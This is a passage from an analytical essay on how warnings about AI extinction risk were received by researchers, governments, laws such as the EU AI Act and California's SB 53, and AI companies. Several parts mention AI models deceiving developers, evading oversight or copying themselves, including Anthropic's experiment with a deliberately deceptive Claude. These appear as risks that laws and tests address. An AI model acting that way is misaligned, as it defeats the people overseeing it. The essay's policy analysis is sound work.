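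That absence was not total, since Stuart Russell had co-written Hawking's article of April 2014. The complaint about expertise became much harder to sustain in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton began to warn of the danger. Galanos treats Hinton's change of position as a turning point, partly because specialists in neural networks had previously avoided the label "AI" for fear of raising unrealistic expectations. A policy paper that repeats Hawking's warning is decent evidence of where officials found the idea, but not of why they acted. It also isn't evidence of whether Hawking was right, because famous people can spread true ideas too.

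Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read three manifestos closely, one for each camp in the debate:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called, stands for people worried about existential risk. MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants governments to halt AI development or control it strictly.
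- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, stands for accelerationists. He believes that everything good comes from growth, and he treats regulators as obstacles.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) stands for critics of present-day AI. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, who may refuse a harmful system even if engineers can build it.

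Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts' visions of the future, their views of society and technology, and how much they leave for people to decide. They conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as predetermined, which narrows the choices governments consider.

Their own readings only partly support this. MIRI, in demanding an "off switch", assumes that governments can still act, and Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that DAIR doesn't treat AI as inevitable. Their sample also consists of manifestos, which people write to rally others, so it will make every camp look more certain than its members are. Using one text per camp hides the variation within each camp. Carlsmith belongs in the same camp as MIRI, but his estimate of the danger is much lower, and his work would have produced a very different reading. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot and not a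 full review.

Their claim that these narratives shape policy would need a different kind of evidence. Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, which they cite, comes closer because the respondents were addressing legislators. A researcher could compare the draft, the responses and the final law to see which requests the legislators granted. Even then, the legislators might have already agreed with a request they granted.

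Bareis and colleagues reviewed a broader sample of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. But much of the field's work appears only in preprints and on forums, so the sample may miss both the best and the worst arguments.

### From preventing extinction to preventing any harm

In the 2010s the phrase "AI safety" mostly belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe, according to Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* loosened that connection in 2016. By 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and they called their own subject "existential safety". Outsiders still understood "AI safety" in its older sense. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes it as a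 field that examined social effects only where humanity's survival is at stake. Burden and co-authors also called their subject "AI existential safety" in their 2023 history.

Albergotti reported that by March 2024 "AI safety" could refer to anything from human extinction to whether image generators produced diverse enough pictures. The mandate of the American AI Safety Institute, since renamed, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. People had also begun to use "existential" more broadly. Wang quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asking during the British summit of November 2023 whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them.

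Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, a term loose enough that different groups can cooperate without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination under safety. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet one document's standard of safety but not the other's.

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of the meanings of words about harm. A word creeps vertically when it comes to cover milder cases and horizontally when it comes to cover new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults at work and abuse online.

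Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to safety. They start from the definition used in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers assess nuclear plants and cockpit displays this way. Relative to that definition, systemic injustice and existential risk are both horizontal additions, and mental wellbeing is a vertical one. So people who complain that work on bias has diluted AI safety are defending a meaning that was itself an extension of an older one.

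Much depends on that baseline. Haslam followed words over decades, whereas Fearnley and Habli also compare how two fields use the same word, as they acknowledge in a footnote. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety tradition to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who started from existential risk. Calling the death of everyone a new kind of harm is also odd, since death is the central case of harm to health. Extinction may differ from other harms mainly in the evidence, because engineers combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and nobody can measure how likely extinction is.

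Fearnley and Habli attribute the broader meaning of "AI safety" largely to technology, because a system that talks with millions of people can do harm that older machines could not. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to stop those efforts. But people worried about extinction had also done some of the broadening, as in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

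Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, told Albergotti the opposite. She said that academic researchers and the trust and safety teams of technology companies had always used a broad meaning, and that the British government tried to narrow it when it set up its AI Safety Institute. Albergotti reports that until recently people who worked on bias and surveillance saw their work as a separate field. Nelson may be right about "safety" inside technology companies, and Albergotti about the phrase "AI safety".

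In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what "AI safety" ought to mean. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They suspect that many researchers would agree if asked, but treat work on privacy or bias as marginal in practice. As part of their evidence, they quote Ahmed and colleagues' description of practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". In their view, the boundary matters because it influences who reads whose work and which experts governments consult.

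Yudkowsky wants separate names because he thinks extinction and unfair bank loans call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti something similar and advised people to name the harm they mean. One could accept this and still put both subjects in one field, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

The broad meaning of "AI safety" makes it harder to measure how far institutions have taken up the extinction argument, because a ministry can fund research on fair lending and truthfully report that it spends money on AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* says one advantage of an engineering-based meaning is that lawmakers could target observable failures without having to judge scenarios about superintelligence. That probably helps if the aim is to pass a law, but it makes the law weaker evidence that lawmakers have taken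 up the argument.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who was spending a year on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that he had recently believed "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Häggström considers the quip exaggerated but regrettably close to the truth.

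The ethicists' case begins with people whom AI systems already harm, such as women and minority applicants whom hiring algorithms reject. Wang points out that these systems can cause such harm while working normally, so a definition of safety built around rare disasters would miss it. Talk of risk to "humanity" also hides the question of whose safety comes first. Some critics go further and object to the ideas behind the concern about extinction. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* reports that Andreessen has embraced the label. The category therefore includes both a man who wants to accelerate AI and people who want to stop it, so it is a poor guide to what either will do.

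Häggström, who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, thinks the dispute depends on whether the existential risk is real. If it is only a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker put it, the money should go elsewhere. If it is real, efforts to silence the people working on it are misguided. He also wants people to stop calling one side's concerns near-term and the other's long-term. A respected forecast in 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years.

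When Häggström planned his essay, he expected to find ethicists and safety researchers each telling the other to step back. He found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists, and that safety researchers rarely complained about ethicists' actual work. This is one participant's reading of the literature, not a count. Ethicists may complain more because they feel crowded out, rightly or wrongly.

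Häggström also argues that ethicists seldom explain what is wrong with the case for existential risk, and he turns to psychology to explain why they reject it anyway. Turning to psychology seems premature, because a critic may reasonably think that people who predict an unprecedented event have to prove it first. Thorstad has also since published the kind of detailed objection that Häggström says is rare.

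In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They analysed the titles and abstracts with text-mining software and by hand. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating the risks of new capabilities. Both groups addressed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

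The comparison is uneven because AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore extended an existing collection with papers from a list of 35 organisations and from individual researchers, and this selection method may explain part of the distance between the two groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on shared problems. This is a modest aim, since an ethicist and a safety researcher can both want companies to disclose more about their models while disagreeing completely about extinction.

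### Did separation from universities cost the field credibility?

Until quite recently most academics considered alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, "very fringe", David Krueger told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own nonprofits, training programmes and forums instead, partly for practical reasons. Universities could not afford to train the largest models, and a paper takes at least three months to get through a conference, a delay that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared to three years in other fields.

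Transformer argues that ideas in this separate world get too little scrutiny. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out a model's internal computations) keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that a small, close-knit set of authors might read too much into signs of "scheming" by AI systems, as researchers who taught language to apes had read too much into the apes' behavior fifty years earlier.

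Funding also connects the people who should be checking one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a project of a centre whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so at least some of this criticism comes from insiders. Some of the criticism in McLean's interviews does too. An automatically generated summary of *Big picture AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists insularity among the mistakes interviewees said the field had made.

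The universities are an imperfect alternative, because reviewers in computer science are overworked and unpaid, and some now have ChatGPT write their reviews. Safety researchers post papers online before anyone has reviewed them, but so do machine-learning researchers of every kind.

It is also unclear whether separation caused the distrust. Krueger's labmates thought he was crazy in 2013, before most of these institutions existed, and the institutions were built partly because universities weren't interested. The field's standing has since improved, though the institutions remain separate. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Progress in AI may explain both changes. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which most American adults expressed confidence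 in scientists, and attributes much of that confidence to peer review and long training. The survey can't show whether legislators discount safety papers for lacking peer review.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to move back to a university. Its code of conduct would have researchers share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Outsiders could then check claims without knowing or trusting the people who made them. One reader who replied to Transformer thought the field also explained itself badly, with raw technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives. Better review would do little to fix that, because few legislators read journals.

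## Official texts: declarations, laws and institutes since 2023

Officials who draft a declaration or a statute can't leave the meaning of "AI safety" open for as long as researchers have, because they need words that dozens of governments will sign or that a court can apply. Since 2023 they have used the terms "extinction", "catastrophic harm", "severe risk", "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk". "Extinction" appears mostly in non-binding texts.

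### Extinction in speeches, catastrophe in the Bletchley Declaration

In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen told members not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI. She then read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which she attributed to hundreds of developers, academics and experts. Because she read it with approval, this was closer to an endorsement than a mention. Her proposals were milder than the warning. She wanted an expert body on AI modelled on the United Nations climate panel, and she offered start-ups time on Europe's public supercomputers.

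Rishi Sunak quoted the same sentence six weeks later. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He told people not to lose sleep over it, but argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify attention. This is probably the closest any head of government came that year to making the existential argument, including its reasoning about small probabilities.

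On 1 November 2023 Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one possible source of that harm. This phrase describes the alignment problem, and China accepted it. The signatories promised only to cooperate on research and policy and to meet again.

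Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the same day. She described AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons as profound threats that people call existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. Both examples involve misuse of AI, and she didn't mention AI systems escaping control. She then asked whether the harm AI was already doing was not existential for its victims, such as a woman threatened with deepfakes, a pensioner who loses his health cover to a faulty algorithm, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She said she raised these harms because a definition of AI safety should address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals.

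None of these harms is existential by Bostrom's definition, however terrible it is for the person. Harris used the word for threats to individuals rather than to humanity, so a count of official uses of "existential" after her speech will mix two meanings. But two days earlier, her own administration had issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order's definition of dangerous models included those capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

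One official publication, the *International AI Safety Report*, has continued to discuss extinction. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report sets out the disagreement among experts but makes no policy recommendations, so a government can nominate experts to the project and welcome the result without taking a side.

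### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, meeting in Seoul in May 2024, described the risks more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", including through deception and unapproved self-replication. They also planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France.

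Sixteen companies signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. No other summit text contains a promise to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it.

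The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement covered access, work and energy use but did not mention loss of control or extinction.

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence of what a government thinks about the risk. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

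Governments moved further in the same direction in New Delhi in February 2026, with a voluntary declaration on the spread of AI's benefits and on secure, trustworthy systems. It again did not mention loss of control or extinction. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, spoke there about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

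Part of this change may have come about because later summits drew many more countries, most of which have no frontier developer. A government without one gains more from cheap access to models than from a clause about controlling them, so it will bargain for access whatever its officials believe about the risk.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

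He was largely right about loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can obtain money and computing power and copy themselves to new machines. In July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The main additions were a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the security services. If anything, the new name brought the institute closer to the narrow meaning of "AI safety", because it excluded the work on bias that the wide meaning covers.

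The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to examine foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

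The word "demonstrable" matters more here than the loss of the word "safety". Officials can show that a model helps with a cyberattack by running the attack in a laboratory, but nobody can demonstrate human extinction, and tests can only show early signs that a model would resist control. A centre that works on demonstrable risks can study those signs, but it is not specifically told to look for them.

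The institutes' international network followed in December 2025, when its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Laws that carry fines

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would cover human extinction, but also much milder harms. One recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" and adds models that copy themselves. Recitals help judges interpret a law but create no duties.

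The articles of the EU's AI Act presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses.

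The code of practice of July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, and may proceed only if they find the model below that level. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the company has five days to send a first report. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission another way.

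California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest provisions cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model before releasing it, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. This last duty addresses a gap in the EU's AI Act, which mainly concerns models on the market, even though a model could escape control before anyone sells it.

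Developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report such cases even if nobody has died. Legislators who worried only about terrorists and hackers would probably not have written this clause.

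New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul justified the alignment by saying that the two states were creating a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind.

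Stronger rules also failed in both states. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings and might give the public a false sense of security. The New York legislature passed a similar ban on release, but the amendments removed it.

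### Fifty deaths and eight billion

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident applies only to foreseeable and material risks. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

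The Californian law covers human extinction if it is caused in one of the three ways, because about eight billion deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 casualties. But its definition does not distinguish an incident that kills 60 people from one that kills eight billion.

Suppose a developer has two models. The first has a 1 per cent chance of helping a poisoner kill 60 people, an expected loss of 0.6 lives. The second has a one-in-100,000 chance of escaping control and killing everyone, an expected loss of 80,000 lives. By expected deaths, the second is more than 100,000 times as dangerous, even without counting future generations. The statute sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, so a company lawyer could plausibly argue that 1 per cent is material and one in 100,000 is not. If that argument were accepted, the developer's framework would have to cover the poisoning risk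 but could omit the risk of human extinction.

A prosecutor can use the law because a court can count casualties and add up repair costs without hearing testimony about whether humanity might end. Most of the duties also apply before any harm occurs, so the attorney general can sue a large developer as soon as it fails to publish a framework, without having to prove anything about superintelligence. A law that banned "unacceptable existential risk" would probably give judges nothing to measure, and companies would contest every application of it.

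The definition also excludes the slow transfer of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody would count only if it destroyed enough property. The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3 per cent of turnover. A fine cannot deter human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect it. The law therefore has to rely on the duties of planning and disclosure that apply beforehand.

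### Washington's voluntary framework and the White House Accord

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. This removed the federal reporting duty and the phrase about evading human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, resemble those in the order he revoked, but that the new order does not require licensing or preclearance.

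Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, refers to "new national security considerations", and most of its instructions concern cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would presumably fall outside the definition. The order doesn't mention loss of control or extinction, and it expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory permits.

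Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because, he said, he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). According to TechTarget, that version reportedly gave the government 90 days of access. The administration did not initially publish the framework that agencies drew up under the order, so outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to. It was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

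On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it at length. The companies promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also promised an internal team and an outside auditor to check these controls, and a board committee to oversee both.

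The second half of that first promise concerns what a model does against its developer's wishes, so the signatories accepted a mild version of the control problem. They did not write about people being unable to regain control, and they accepted no penalty. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they also did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

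The accord might still have legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that if a company breaks a public promise, regulators or private parties could sue it for unfair or deceptive practices, and that courts may come to treat the four steps as the ordinary standard of care. Any such case would be about honesty or negligence and could succeed without addressing existential risk.

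The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text | Word for the risk | Loss of control or extinction named? | Duty | Sanction | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | "Risk of extinction", in a quotation | Extinction | None | None | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | "Issues of control" | None beyond cooperation | None | Nobody |
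| Seoul texts, 2024 | "Severe risks" | Evading human oversight | Voluntary company thresholds | None | The companies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Risks in general | Neither | None | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Security and trust | Neither | None | None | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Systemic risk" | Control, in a recital | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, on the EU market |
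| EU code of practice, 2025 | "Systemic risk" | Loss of control | Assess it and decide whether to proceed | Through the AI Act | The developer; the Commission under the Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | "Catastrophic risk" | Evading control | Publish a framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "Catastrophic risk" | Evading control | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer |
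| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | "National security considerations" | Neither | On agencies; voluntary for developers | None | The developer |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Named threats, unintended behaviour | Neither by name; "alignment" | Voluntary controls and audits | None of its own | The companies |

### Have officials diluted the argument?

The table supports the argument that official warnings have weakened. The only text in it that contains the word "extinction" is a speech by von der Leyen. Within fifteen months, the summit governments moved from warning of catastrophe at Bletchley to emphasising inclusion in Paris. The US federal government replaced a mandatory reporting scheme that mentioned the evasion of human control with a voluntary one that doesn't.

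But the European and Californian laws don't fit this account. They avoid the most dramatic word, yet they attach duties and fines to loss of control, in provisions that would be odd if they were meant only to prevent misuse. The European code and SB 53 both came after the Paris summit, and Crowell & Moring lists further state laws since then, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits and new ones in California that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

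The absence of "extinction" from a statute is weak evidence that legislators discounted the risk, since they have good practical reasons to prefer a harm that courts can measure. Its absence from a summit declaration is slightly stronger evidence, because no court has to apply a declaration, but the need for consensus could also explain it. The powers that officials declined to take are better evidence. Newsom and Hochul had bills before them that would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and neither California nor New York now has such a ban. Only the European Commission has an explicit power to take a frontier model off the market because of the model's risks, and that power applies only within the European Union.

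This is still compatible with several views of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely in the next few years could reasonably want disclosure first, and a power to stop models later if the disclosures show it is needed.

### "Super Intelligence" as the American name for all AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). For now, the new term keeps the legal meaning of the old one, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). "Super Intelligence" therefore officially includes a program that sorts job applications for a federal agency.

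Elsewhere, "superintelligence" still refers to the kind of AI that the existential argument is about. A pending bill in Congress would ban superintelligence and, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, defines it partly by an ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Officials at federal agencies now have to use another term when they discuss that possibility.

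Trump adopted as praise a term that Bostrom had used as a warning, but nothing suggests that he chose it to obscure the argument. He wrote in the order that it better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's unpopularity, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

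The order has no penalties and binds no private company, but Trump kept pushing for the change. In October he wrote that the White House considers people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, Arnold & Porter report. In late November he announced that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory, without explaining for whom, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. His science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, and only Congress could enact one. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

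*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article from the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, illustrates the confusion that may follow. It uses "SI" for the ordinary software that armies use today. A few paragraphs later, it also applies the term to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about humanity losing control to a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

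The word "superintelligence" also became a small diplomatic problem. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology superintelligence. China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When asked about the name, a Chinese spokesperson said that China respects the wording the American side has adopted, but continued to say "artificial intelligence" in the same answer. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* prints the answer in Arabic.

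Xi came closer than Trump to addressing the control problem. At the White House, he said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt America's progress and that the two leaders had not spent much time on AI.

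His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more substantial agenda in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Berkowitz had pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Later in November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks.

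## What AI companies say about extinction and what they decide

In most of the world, only the developer can hold back a frontier model because of its risks. Developers' decisions are therefore better evidence of concern than the statements their leaders sign, if the developer gives something up and outsiders can check the decision. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have warned of extinction for years while selling some of the most capable models.

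### Promises from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's leaders were writing about existential risk before they signed the extinction statement in May 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published earlier that year, acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious, but promised that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which OpenAI published eight days before the statement, raised the idea that leading developers, including OpenAI, might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. It envisaged an international inspectorate to back the agreement but did not suggest a rate.

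Anthropic had to explain why it was building a technology that its founders feared. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they had left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first, and that they believed leading on safety meant building advanced models. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, that would deceive its users, so that his colleagues could test whether standard training removed the deception. That experiment requires a model advanced enough to deceive people. The weakness of this argument is that it justifies building frontier models, which a company with no fear of extinction would also do.

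In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other machines or helping a novice make a bioweapon, and would not release a model that was too risky until sufficient safeguards were in place. It sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. Other developers soon wrote similar policies.

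In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because testers thought the model might help novices build bioweapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not finished defining level 4, although its 2023 policy had promised to plan a level ahead. Anthropic had published thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning of it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had dropped the promise to plan ahead while keeping the one about safeguards.

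Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such policies even though they are vague and companies keep changing them. He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases rough and improves as it learns, and he thinks a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He would rather critics looked at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. That seems fair for a young field, but it also matters whether the revisions make the policies stricter or looser. A company has the most reason to loosen a safety rule when the rule starts to cost it money, and hardly anyone outside the company notices when it does, whereas customers complain when an update makes a product worse.

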